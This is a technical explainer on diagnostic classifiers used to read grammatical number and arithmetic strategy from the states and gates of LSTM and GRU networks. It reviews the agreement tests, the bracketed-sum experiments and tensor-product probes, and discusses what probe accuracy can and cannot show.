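# Diagnostic classifiers on LSTM states and gates: what reading a property at each timestep can and cannot show

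## LSTMs, grammatical number and diagnostic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. The network itself stays fixed while the classifier is trained. The property can be anything a researcher can label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the classifier predicts the property better than chance on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property in a form the classifier can use.

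Researchers at the University of Amsterdam introduced the term "diagnostic classifier" in 2016, in work on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. These networks produce new activations after every word, so a classifier's accuracy can be measured separately at each word of a sentence. This made the method attractive for studying when a network encodes a property and where it stores it. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a long short-term memory network (LSTM) used as a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, to study how the model keeps track of a subject's number until the verb. Researchers disagree about how much a high accuracy reveals about how the network works.

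### The LSTM

The simplest recurrent network has a single state vector, which it recomputes at every word from the new word and the previous state. In theory, that state can carry information over any distance. In practice, such networks often fail to learn dependencies between distant words, because the training signal that connects two words fades quickly with distance (Hupkes, 2020, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*). Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the LSTM in 1997 to address this problem. An LSTM layer passes two vectors from one word to the next, the hidden state $h_t$ and the memory cell $c_t$, and three further vectors, the gates, control the flow of information between them.

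At each timestep $t$ the layer receives an input vector $x_t$ and computes the following:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network learns the weights in the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ during training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

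The forget gate $f_t$ multiplies the old contents of the memory cell, so an entry close to 1 preserves the old value and an entry close to 0 erases it. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is computed from the current word and the previous hidden state, and the input gate $i_t$ scales how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. A unit, meaning one position in these vectors, can therefore hold a value over many words if its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0. All three gates depend only on the current input and the previous hidden state, not directly on the memory cell, so a value that the output gate blocks at one timestep does not influence the gates at the next.

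Take the sentence *The key to the cabinets over there is …*. Counting starts at the subject, so *key* is timestep 0, *cabinets* is timestep 3 and the verb *is* is timestep 6. Suppose that one unit codes singular as a positive value and plural as a negative one, and that its cell stands at +0.20 after the opening *The*. With invented gate values, the unit might behave like this:

| Timestep | Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory cell |
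|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | key | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.80 | +0.74 |
| 1 | to | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.73 |
| 2 | the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 3 | cabinets | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.80 | +0.66 |
| 4 | over | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 5 | there | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.63 |

At *key*, the gates clear out the old cell value and write the new one. At *cabinets*, the candidate is strongly negative because the noun is plural, but the input gate lets through only a twentieth of it. If the gates had taken the same values at *cabinets* as at *key*, the cell would have dropped to −0.65 and the unit would now code plural. Because the output gate scales what reaches the hidden state, the same information can be clear in one component of the layer and faint in another. If the gate is at 0.10 at timestep 2, the unit's hidden state is only 0.06, although the cell holds 0.71. If the gate opens to 0.90 at timestep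 5, the hidden state rises to 0.50.

The language model in most of the studies has two such layers. The first layer receives a learned vector for each word, and the second receives the hidden state of the first. An output layer turns the second layer's hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

### The number agreement test

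A third-person present-tense English verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, however many words separate them. In the example sentence, the verb must be *is* because the head, *key*, is singular, even though the nearest noun is the plural *cabinets*. A noun that comes between the head and the verb and differs in number from the head is called an attractor. People occasionally make the verb agree with an attractor, and psycholinguists had studied these errors for decades before anyone tested LSTMs on such sentences.

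Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made agreement into a test for these networks. A language model reads the sentence up to the word before the verb, which in the example leaves it at timestep 5. The researcher then compares two of the probabilities in its output, and the model passes if

$$P(\textit{is} \mid \textit{The key to the cabinets over there}) > P(\textit{are} \mid \textit{The key to the cabinets over there}).$$

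Neither form has to be the most probable next word. Only the order of the two counts, so random choice gives 50%.

Most agreement in ordinary text is easy. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia and found that a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in only 4.2% of them. Cases with attractors separate the models much better. A 50-unit LSTM trained directly to predict the verb's number erred in 0.83% of all cases, but in 17.6% of those with four attractors. A same-sized LSTM trained only to predict the next word erred in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than chance on the hardest. A far larger language model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units, erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction by itself does not teach an LSTM this kind of dependency.

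Two years later Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained language models on 80 million words of Wikipedia text in each of four languages and searched widely for good training settings. On the 2016 test sentences, their English LSTM approached the accuracy of the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on number. They left open which differences from Linzen and colleagues' language model accounted for the improvement. Across the 68 English variants they trained, models that predicted words better in general also tended to do better on agreement (accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Most later work on agreement inside LSTMs studies the English model they released, which has two layers of 650 units.

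Gulordava and colleagues also built a new test set. In *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*, a model might choose the right verb form merely because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To remove such cues, they made nine nonsense variants of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* becomes *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The English set has 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense variants. The five best models averaged 81.0% accuracy on the originals and 74.1% on the nonsense variants, while always picking the more frequent verb form gave 65.9% and 42.5%.

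The set is so small that a single original sentence moves the first score by 2.4 percentage points, and it covers only two constructions. In one, an embedded clause separates the subject from its verb. In the other, two conjoined verbs agree with each other, as *presents* and *states* do above, so the word that reveals the number is itself a verb. Accuracy on the original sentences of the conjoined type was only 67.5%, which the paper attributes to ambiguous cases such as *if you have any questions or need/needs*, where *needs* also makes sense as a noun. Neither construction covers a subject with a plain prepositional phrase, like *the key to the cabinets*. For more varied sentences, researchers went back to the Wikipedia collection of 2016. Giulianelli and colleagues could select sentences from it with exactly five words between subject and verb and an attractor three words after the subject,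 which is the pattern of the sentence about the key.

### How a diagnostic classifier works

The agreement test measures only the network's output. The obvious way to study its internal states is to plot the activations, as Linzen and colleagues did for their 50-unit network. They found one unit that consistently tracked the number of the main subject and another that tracked the number of the most recent noun. The two-layer model of 2018 produces 6,500 values per word (650 units, five components, two layers), which is too many to inspect by eye. Number may also be encoded in a combination of hundreds of units, none of which looks interesting alone.

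A diagnostic classifier searches for such a combination. Its usual form is a logistic regression on one activation vector $a$, for instance the memory cell of the second layer just after the word *over*:

$$P(\text{plural} \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 a_1 + \dots + w_{650} a_{650} + b)}}$$

There is one weight $w_j$ for each unit and one constant $b$, 651 numbers in all. The classifier answers "plural" when $w \cdot a + b$ is above zero. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary in a space of 650 dimensions, with the vector $w$ at right angles to the boundary and pointing to the plural side. A high accuracy means that a flat boundary separates most singular cases from most plural ones, a property that goes by the name of linear separability. To find the weights, a researcher minimises the cross-entropy over the training examples,

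$$-\sum_n \big[\, y_n \log p_n + (1 - y_n) \log (1 - p_n) \,\big],$$

where $y_n$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $p_n$ is the predicted probability of plural. This function is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. The researcher freezes the network. Its weights keep the values they had after language-model training, and the classifier's errors do not flow back into them. The 2016 number prediction network also had a logistic regression on top, but there the two learned together, so its accuracy reflects what an LSTM can learn under instruction and says nothing about what a language model picks up unprompted.
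2. The frozen network reads a collection of sentences, and the researcher saves the activations. With five components in each of two layers, a sentence of $n$ words gives $5 \times 2 \times n$ vectors. The key sentence up to its verb has eight words and gives 80.
3. Every vector gets a label. Giulianelli and colleagues used the number of the main verb, so all 80 vectors count as singular, including those at *cabinets* and even those at the opening *The*, before the subject has appeared.
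4. The researcher trains a separate classifier for each component, ten in this case. The training set may pool all timesteps, as it did in their first experiment with 1,000 sentences, or contain only one.
5. The classifiers then predict the labels of new sentences, and the researcher compares their accuracy with chance. Chance is 50% only if the two labels are equally common. In the Wikipedia collection 68% of subjects are singular, so a classifier that always answered "singular" would be right 68% of the time.

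The last step needs new sentences because a classifier with hundreds of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data. With enough weights, it can even fit random labels, in which case its accuracy on the training examples is uninformative.

### Origins of the method

Three papers from 2016 set out versions of this procedure for different kinds of network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a classifier of the form $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ to every layer of an image recognition network. With two classes, this classifier reduces to the logistic regression above. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once, and claimed only that a probe measures how linearly separable the classes are at a given layer. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary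 Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on vectors that represent whole sentences. Earlier analyses had linked particular hidden units of a particular model to linguistic features, whereas a prediction task works for sentence vectors from any model.

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) introduced the version for sequences, and the name, in *Diagnostic classifiers*. They had trained gated recurrent networks, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to work out arithmetic expressions such as *( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) )*, and wanted to know what strategy the networks followed. A strategy implies a value that the network should have after each symbol, such as a running total. The researcher uses these values as targets, one per timestep, and trains a classifier (for numerical targets, a linear regression) to predict them from the hidden state. Veldhoen and colleagues kept it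 linear so that it would read out information that was already there and do no complex computation of its own. They took accurate predictions as support for the hypothesis that the network computes those values.

That claim goes well beyond linear separability, and it grew as researchers applied the method to language. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) extended the arithmetic study in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'* and argued that the method, unlike most visualisation, would scale up to larger networks and real-life data. Giulianelli and colleagues then took accuracy significantly above chance as evidence that an LSTM is "computing or keeping track of" the information the classifier predicts. After altering the activations in an experiment, they added that diagnostic classifiers can pick up features "actually used by the LSTM".

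### Decodable, stored, used

Phrases like these cover three different claims about a property such as number. The weakest is that number is *decodable*, meaning that a given kind of classifier predicts it from the activations, above chance, on new sentences. A stronger claim is that the network *stores* number, meaning that its state carries the subject's number from one timestep to the next. The strongest is that the network *uses* what it stores, meaning that whether it predicts *is* or *are* depends on the stored number.

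A classifier can decode the subject's number from an LSTM's state even if the LSTM has not stored it. At timestep 6 of the *key* sentence, the network has just read *is*, so a classifier can get the number from the verb even if the LSTM lost track of the subject at *cabinets*. In sentences without an attractor, any noun between the subject and verb has the subject's number, so a classifier that has learned to detect the number of the latest noun will do well even if the LSTM has no memory of the subject. A classifier can also decode a property from a network that has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network with random weights, its layers lowered the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

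The gap between storing and using follows from the output layer. If $u_{is}$ and $u_{are}$ are the output weights for the two verb forms and $d_{is}$ and $d_{are}$ their constants, the softmax gives

$$\log \frac{P(\textit{is})}{P(\textit{are})} = (u_{is} - u_{are}) \cdot h_5 + (d_{is} - d_{are}),$$

where $h_5$ is the hidden state of the second layer at timestep 5. Only the part of $h_5$ that lies along $u_{is} - u_{are}$ affects the choice of verb. Number may be perfectly decodable along some other direction, or from a unit of the memory cell whose output gate is shut, and make no difference to the result at that point. At earlier timesteps no such short formula exists, because anything in the state may influence later words through the gates. To find out whether the network uses a piece of information there, a researcher has to change it and see whether the verb changes.

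A failed classifier also proves little, because the network may encode the property in a form the classifier cannot read. Suppose a network marks singular by giving two units the same sign and plural by giving them opposite signs. The two units fully determine the number, but no weighted sum of them separates singular from plural, so a logistic regression stays at chance. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in real gated recurrent networks, which encode the position of a word in concentric shells that a flat boundary cannot separate. The result also depends on the choice of labels. Linear classifiers on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello reached 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", and 99% when they were "mine" and "yours".

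The Othello network was a transformer, the architecture that has since replaced the LSTM in language modelling. Hupkes wrote in 2020 that attention-based networks, which include transformers, outperformed recurrent ones in most applied domains. Linear classifiers have remained widely used through this change. Almost all the models in the 2026 survey are transformers, and linear probing is one of the standard tools it covers. Lee and colleagues also report a distinction between the hypothesis that a linear probe can measure a concept and the hypothesis that adding a vector to the activations can change it.

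## Tests on small networks trained to do arithmetic

Researchers developed the diagnostic classifier on arithmetic, a simpler task than language modelling, because they could write down every intermediate step of a possible solution. Nobody knows exactly what a language model should have worked out after each word of a sentence, and a model can often predict the next word through shortcuts that have little to do with grammar. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, trained small recurrent networks to calculate bracketed sums and tested two explicit hypotheses about how the networks did it.

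### The task and the networks

The expressions use a vocabulary of 25 symbols, made up of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, a plus, a minus and two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so an expression with nine numbers also has eight operators and sixteen brackets, for a total of 33 symbols.

Most of the analysis concerns gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have one state vector $h_t$ and two gates. The reset gate $r_t$ scales how much of the previous state enters the candidate for the new one. The update gate $z_t$ sets, for each unit, how much of the old value stays and how much of the candidate replaces it:

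$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

When a unit's update gate is near 1, the unit keeps its old value (Veldhoen and colleagues defined this gate the opposite way in 2016). A GRU has no separate memory cell and no output gate, so $h_t$ must hold everything it carries forward. Here $h_t$ had only 15 units, and each symbol entered the network as a vector of two numbers.

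Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs, each on 15,000 expressions, with 3,000 expressions at each length of one, two, four, five and seven numbers. A linear output layer computed an answer from the state after the last symbol, and the only training signal was the squared error of that answer, with no feedback on intermediate values. On new expressions of up to nine numbers, the error of most GRUs rose slowly with length. In her 2020 thesis, Hupkes trained 20 LSTMs in the same way. Neither the GRUs nor the LSTMs did noticeably worse at the lengths missing from the training set. Simple recurrent networks without gates had much higher errors, and three of the 20 failed even on expressions with three numbers.

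### From a procedure to a list of targets

A person reading such an expression from left to right could solve it in at least two ways. One is the *recursive* strategy, which is to work out each bracketed part separately. At an opening bracket, the person saves the result so far and the operator that follows it, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, they use the saved operator to combine the saved result with the new one. Because brackets can be nested, this strategy needs a stack, a list from which the most recently added item is removed first.

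The *cumulative* strategy (called "incremental" in the 2016 paper) keeps a single running result and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It doesn't need to store partial results, but it must track whether to add or subtract the next number, a variable Hupkes and colleagues call the mode. Computing the mode requires remembering earlier operators. In ( 8 − ( ( 5 − 7 ) − 2 ) ) the 2 must be added, and in ( 8 + ( ( 5 − 7 ) − 2 ) ) it must be subtracted, although the seven symbols just before it are the same in both. The cumulative strategy therefore also uses a stack, but only for modes.

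Each strategy fixes a value for every timestep. For ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), the values are as follows:

| Symbol | Cumulative result | Mode | Recursive result | Results set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | + | 5 | 0 |
| − | 5 | − | 5 | 0 |
| ( | 5 | − | 0 | 0, 5 |
| 2 | 3 | − | 2 | 0, 5 |
| + | 3 | − | 2 | 0, 5 |
| 3 | 0 | − | 5 | 0, 5 |
| ) | 0 | − | 0 | 0 |
| ) | 0 | + | 0 | none |

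In 5 − (2 + 3), the running result after the 2 is 3 under the cumulative strategy, because 5 − 2 = 3. The plus sign inside the bracket leaves the mode at minus, so this strategy also subtracts the next number, 3. Under the recursive strategy, the running result after the 2 is 2, because it includes only the inner bracket so far.

These columns become the targets of the diagnostic classifiers. For a running result, the classifier is a linear regression on the GRU's state,

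$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b,$$

with 15 weights and one constant that stay the same at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues trained one such classifier on the cumulative results and another on the recursive results, and a third classifier to predict the mode. If the best GRU follows one of the two strategies, the classifier for that strategy should fit better.

### A good fit with exceptions

The cumulative classifier fitted much better. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with their targets, against 0.52 for the recursive classifier, which corresponds to about 90% and 27% of the variance. The mode classifier reached an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 on those with nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network was unlikely to use a fully recursive strategy and that its procedure was roughly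 similar to the cumulative one.

The classifier's predictions also differed systematically from the targets. Under the cumulative strategy, the running result changes only at numbers, not at brackets or operators, but the values the classifier read from the GRU changed at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that a hypothesis in which the network integrates each number more gradually would fit its behavior better.

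A more serious misfit depends on the shape of the expression. The cumulative classifiers did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − 5 ) − 4 ), and poorly on right-branching ones, such as ( 3 − ( 1 − ( 5 − 4 ) ) ). The GRU itself also made its largest errors on right-branching expressions.

Veldhoen and two colleagues interpreted the misfit in opposite ways in their two papers on this experiment. In the shorter paper, they considered it consistent with the cumulative strategy, arguing that a network can process left-branching expressions locally and has trouble with larger stacks. In the longer paper, they called it inconsistent with the strategy. Under the procedure as they wrote it, a left-branching expression needs the stack constantly, because each closing bracket restores the mode for the number that follows. In a right-branching expression, all the closing brackets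 come at the end, when no numbers are left to add, so nothing on the stack affects the answer. The written procedure therefore predicts that right-branching expressions are easier.

The 2016 paper also reports relatively high errors on the shortest expressions. These errors occur in the running result for expressions with one number and in the mode for expressions with two numbers. A network that followed the cumulative procedure exactly would have no difficulty with either.

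The shape of the expression also affects how well the experiment separates the two strategies. In a left-branching expression, all the opening brackets come first, while the running result is still 0. The recursive strategy's reset to 0 therefore changes nothing, and the recursive and cumulative results are identical at every symbol. In a right-branching expression, they differ from the second opening bracket until close to the end. The cumulative classifier thus fitted best where the two strategies give the same results and worst where they differ.

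### Why beating a rival is not enough

The correlations compare only two hypotheses, and a network that follows some other procedure could favor the same one. Suppose that a network kept separate totals of the numbers that count as positive and those that count as negative, and that its output layer subtracted one from the other at the end. A linear classifier with weights +1 and −1 on these totals would give the exact cumulative result at every symbol. After the 2 in ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), for example, the totals would be 5 and 2, and the classifier would give 5 − 2 = 3. Its correlation with the cumulative targets would be 1, although the network never computes a running result before the final step. Keeping the classifier linear does not prevent this, because subtraction is itself a linear operation.

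Part of each score also does not depend on which strategy the network follows. Both strategies end with the correct answer, which training forced the network to make available to a linear output layer after the last symbol. The two sets of targets also overlap. In the example above they agree at five of the nine symbols, so the recursive classifier could still predict some of its targets from a network that followed the cumulative strategy perfectly. Only the scores at symbols where the hypotheses disagree help to distinguish them, and the overall correlations mix these scores with the rest.

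The recursive strategy's low score does not rule that strategy out either, because a linear regression may be unable to read the results of the inner brackets even if the network computes them. Hupkes and colleagues therefore called the strategy only "unlikely".

Hupkes's thesis proposes a refined version to account for the misfit. A network could use its stack only when a minus precedes an opening bracket, since a plus in that position never changes the sign of the numbers inside. Left-branching expressions would then leave the stack almost empty, which would explain why they are easy. In this version, the network must track whether the current input is within the scope of a minus, as 2 and 3 are in ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), and how many brackets have to close before that scope ends.

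Hupkes trained classifiers for both properties on the states of the GRUs and LSTMs. The classifiers could decode the scope of a minus from virtually all the networks, and they predicted the number of brackets still to close with very low error. She took this as confirmation of the refined strategy. The result fits that strategy, but a full stack would also contain the pending minus signs, so scope could be decodable from a network that used the stack at every bracket. The refinement also explains the ease of left-branching expressions better than the difficulty of right-branching ones, because in right-branching expressions the network would store more but still not need what it had stored.

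### One unit or many

A classifier's weights may not show where in the network a property resides. Hupkes and colleagues had already found some hints about location by plotting the 15 units of the best GRU. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus. The output layer gave the first unit a negative weight but hardly used the twelfth, so a unit can evidently follow the mode closely and still have little direct effect on the answer.

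Hupkes examined the question more systematically with the classifiers for minus scope on the best GRU and the best LSTM. Both classifiers gave large weights to several units, which could suggest that the networks spread the property across much of the state. She then tested each unit separately by setting all the other weights to zero and measuring the classifier's accuracy. In each network, a single unit predicted minus scope almost perfectly.

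The weights and the masking test give different impressions because training a classifier does not favor the smallest sufficient set of units. If several units carry related information, many combinations of weights separate the two classes about equally well, and training may settle on one that uses them all. Hupkes suggested that the additional units could be traces of earlier attempts during training, make the network more robust, or be a by-product of related functions.

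A positive result from this test is stronger evidence than a negative one. The test uses each unit's weight from a classifier fitted to all 15 units together, without refitting it for that unit alone. The weighted value of a unit that carries the property may therefore fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold, making the unit appear uninformative. A unit that succeeds must carry the property, although this doesn't show that the network relies on it. Later work on language models also found individual units that carry grammatical number.

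### Reading the gates

The 2017 paper left analysis of the gates for later work and warned that linear classifiers on them need extra care. It reported how often each gate of the best GRU was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly shut (below 0.1). Some units had an update gate near 1 for a substantial part of the time and so acted as memory. Several reset gates were often near 0, which removes the previous state from the candidate state. These figures indicate how a unit behaves but not what information controls it.

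In the thesis, Hupkes applied diagnostic classifiers to both gates of the best GRU. She expected different results from those for the state. A gate regulates what the network keeps and replaces, so it has use for information about scope or mode. It has no obvious use for the running result, because whether the total stands at 3 or at 30 makes no difference to how the next number should enter it. She tested five variables:

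| Variable | What the classifier had to predict | Result on the gates |
|---|---|---|
| Minus scope | whether the current symbol is within the scope of a minus | among the best |
| Brackets to close | how many brackets must close before that scope ends | among the best |
| Mode | whether the next number counts as positive or negative | clearly lower |
| Mode switch | whether the mode changes at this timestep | decodable to some extent |
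| Running result | the cumulative total so far | very low accuracy |

The update gate gave a higher accuracy than the reset gate for all five variables. Hupkes took the order of the variables as further confirmation of the refined strategy, in which the network derives the mode from the two scope variables. The failure on the running result shows that a classifier cannot decode every variable from these gates, even though the network computes them from a state in which the running result is clearly decodable. However, the size of the difference between minus scope and the running result is hard to interpret. Minus scope has two possible values and the running result has dozens, so the same accuracy would mean something different for each.

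When Hupkes repeated the masking test on the gates, no single gate unit predicted minus scope with high accuracy, whereas one unit of the state had been enough. She attributed this difference to the wiring of the GRU. The network computes each gate value from the whole previous state, so a single state unit can influence every gate value at the next timestep, but each gate value multiplies only one state unit. For minus scope to affect how several units change, each of their gates has to receive it separately.

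This explanation follows from the equations and would apply to an LSTM too, since each of its gate values also multiplies a single unit. But the evidence and the update gate's lead both come from one GRU with 15 units. A second GRU trained on the same task could divide the computation between its gates differently.

### Probes built from a fitted structure

A low score is easier to interpret when we already know what the state contains. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to read six random tokens from a set of 20 and then output them in either the same or reverse order. Each network had 256 hidden units. Its encoder read the sequence, and its decoder produced the output from the encoder's final state. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on new sequences, so the final state must contain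 every token and its position.

Zhang and McCoy then tested a specific hypothesis about how the state combines the tokens. In a tensor product representation, each token has a vector $f$, called a filler, and each position has a vector $r$, called a role. The product $f r^\top$ binds a token to a position, and the sum of all the products represents the sequence. Applied to the shorter sequence 2, 1, 7, the hypothesis is that

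$$h \approx W \, \text{vec}\big(f_{2} r_{\text{first}}^\top + f_{1} r_{\text{second}}^\top + f_{7} r_{\text{third}}^\top\big) + b,$$

where $\text{vec}$ lays out the entries of the matrix as one long vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted the fillers, the roles, $W$ and $b$ to the states of each frozen network. For the LSTM, they fitted the hidden state and the memory cell together.

To check the fit, the researchers replaced the encoder's final state with the approximation and let the decoder continue from there. The decoder still produced the correct sequence at least 99.9% of the time in all six combinations of network and task. The approximation accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance in the states, and about 97% in both LSTMs, so the part it missed made almost no difference to the output. This is stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy, because the decoder has to produce its output from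 the proposed structure.

The fitted structure also yields linear probes without further training on labels. Multiplying $h - b$ by an approximate inverse of $W$ recovers the sum of products. Multiplying that sum by a vector $u_j$, for which $r_j \cdot u_j$ is 1 and $r_i \cdot u_j$ is 0 for every other position, removes all the products except the one for position $j$ and leaves an estimate of its filler. Comparing this estimate with the 20 token vectors identifies the token. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one weight matrix and one constant vector, as in a trained linear probe.

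On the simple recurrent networks, trained probes identified the token at every position with at least 99.8% accuracy, and constructed probes with at least 93%. The gated networks gave much lower figures at some positions. The accuracies for the LSTM were as follows, in per cent (guessing would give 5%):

| Position in the input | Copy, trained | Copy, constructed | Reverse, trained | Reverse, constructed |
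|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| 2 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 82.7 |
| 5 | 85.1 | 71.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| 6 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The GRU showed a similar pattern, with the trained probe's accuracy falling to a low of 58.7% at the first position of the reversal task. In both gated networks, the probes were mostly less accurate on tokens that the decoder outputs late. In the reversal task, the LSTM outputs the first input token last, and a trained probe got that token wrong in a third of cases, although the network never did. The constructed probe was almost ten percentage points more accurate on that token. If both probes read the same vector, training had not found the best available linear classifier.

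A sum of products can describe the state well even though a linear probe cannot separate its terms. For example, suppose the state for two digits $a$ and $b$ is the single number $10a + b$, so that 2 and 7 give 27. This is a tensor product representation whose roles are the numbers 10 and 1. A decoder can recover both digits by first identifying the 2, then subtracting 20 and reading the remaining 7. A linear function of the state cannot isolate the second digit, because the two roles point in the same direction and differ only in size, so no $u_j$ removes one and keeps the other. Other researchers have found layered codes with this property in GRUs, and Zhang and McCoy note that their formalism covers these codes.

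Zhang and McCoy probed only the final state, not the gates or intermediate states, so their figures do not apply directly to a timestep-by-timestep analysis. The figures do show how badly a linear classifier can underestimate what a trained GRU or LSTM encodes. The arithmetic GRU could in principle compute the result of each inner bracket, as the recursive strategy requires, and store it in a layered code of this kind. A linear regression on its state might still show no more than the correlation of 0.52.

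## Reading number from the states and gates of a language model

Unlike the arithmetic task, ordinary English has no list of correct intermediate values, so Giulianelli and colleagues gave each sentence a single label, singular or plural, to match its main verb. They trained classifiers to predict this label from every component of the English model that Gulordava and colleagues had released. They then compared accuracy across components, across words, and between sentences where the model chose the right verb form and those where it chose the wrong one.

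Giulianelli and colleagues began by repeating the agreement test. The model chose the right form in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense variants, both about three percentage points below the published figures. For the original sentences, that is a difference of about one sentence. The researchers could not explain the gap, because the released script gave exactly the same results as their own. However, the published figures are averages over five models, and they tested only one.

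### Training and test sentences

The classifiers were trained on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each had exactly five words between subject and verb, at least one word before the subject and at least one after the verb. *The key to the cabinets over there is missing* has nine words, the minimum under these conditions, and gives nine vectors per component.

Each component had one classifier, trained on the vectors from all timesteps together. This gave it at least 9,000 training vectors, but they provide much less information than 9,000 independent examples would, because vectors from the same sentence share a label and much of their content. Pooling also gives little weight to the words that matter most for memory, which are those between the subject and the verb. In a 25-word sentence, only five of the 25 vectors come from these words.

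Giulianelli and colleagues tested on sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, as in the sentence about the key. They divided these into a "correct" set, in which the model gave the right verb form the higher probability, and a "wrong" set, in which it did not. They aimed for 100 sentences in each set but accepted as few as 50 when they could not find enough. Hupkes reports that the model gets 93.9% of the Wikipedia test cases right, so failures are rare.

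### Accuracy by component

The published averages cover a wider range of test sentences, with five to seven words between subject and verb and attractors in various positions. Each figure is also an average over timesteps:

| Layer | Component | Correct sentences | Wrong sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| First | Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
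| First | Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| First | Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| First | Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Second | Hidden state | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Second | Memory cell | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Second | Forget gate | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Second | Input gate | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Second | Output gate | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Every component of the second layer gave a higher accuracy than any component of the first. Giulianelli and colleagues suggested that the second layer reaches the level of abstraction that best captures long-distance dependencies. A simpler explanation also fits the results. The second layer receives the subject's number through the first layer's hidden state at timestep 0 and can then store it in its own memory cell, so the first layer does not have to keep a copy.

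The difference between correct and wrong sentences is almost the same for all five components of the second layer, at 25 to 28 percentage points. The model's errors could still come mainly from one faulty component, such as an input gate that opened at the wrong noun. That component would not have to stand out, because the components feed into each other at every timestep and a fault in one soon reaches the rest.

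### Accuracy over the sentence

Word-by-word accuracy is highest at or just after the subject and the verb, and lower in between. Giulianelli and colleagues found these two peaks in both correct and wrong sentences, at every distance and attractor position they tried. They concluded that the model learns to recognise the number of subject nouns and present-tense verbs.

A classifier can get the number from the verb itself, so the peak in accuracy at the verb is not evidence of memory. The network receives the original sentence with the correct verb, so accuracy also rises at the verb in sentences where it had given the wrong form a higher probability.

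The words in between are more informative. Accuracy falls at the attractor, and the curves for correct and wrong sentences separate there. Sentences without an attractor show no comparable drop at that position. Accuracy then recovers for all the second-layer components in the correct sentences, but not in the wrong ones. The curves for the second layer's memory cell and hidden state are the steadiest.

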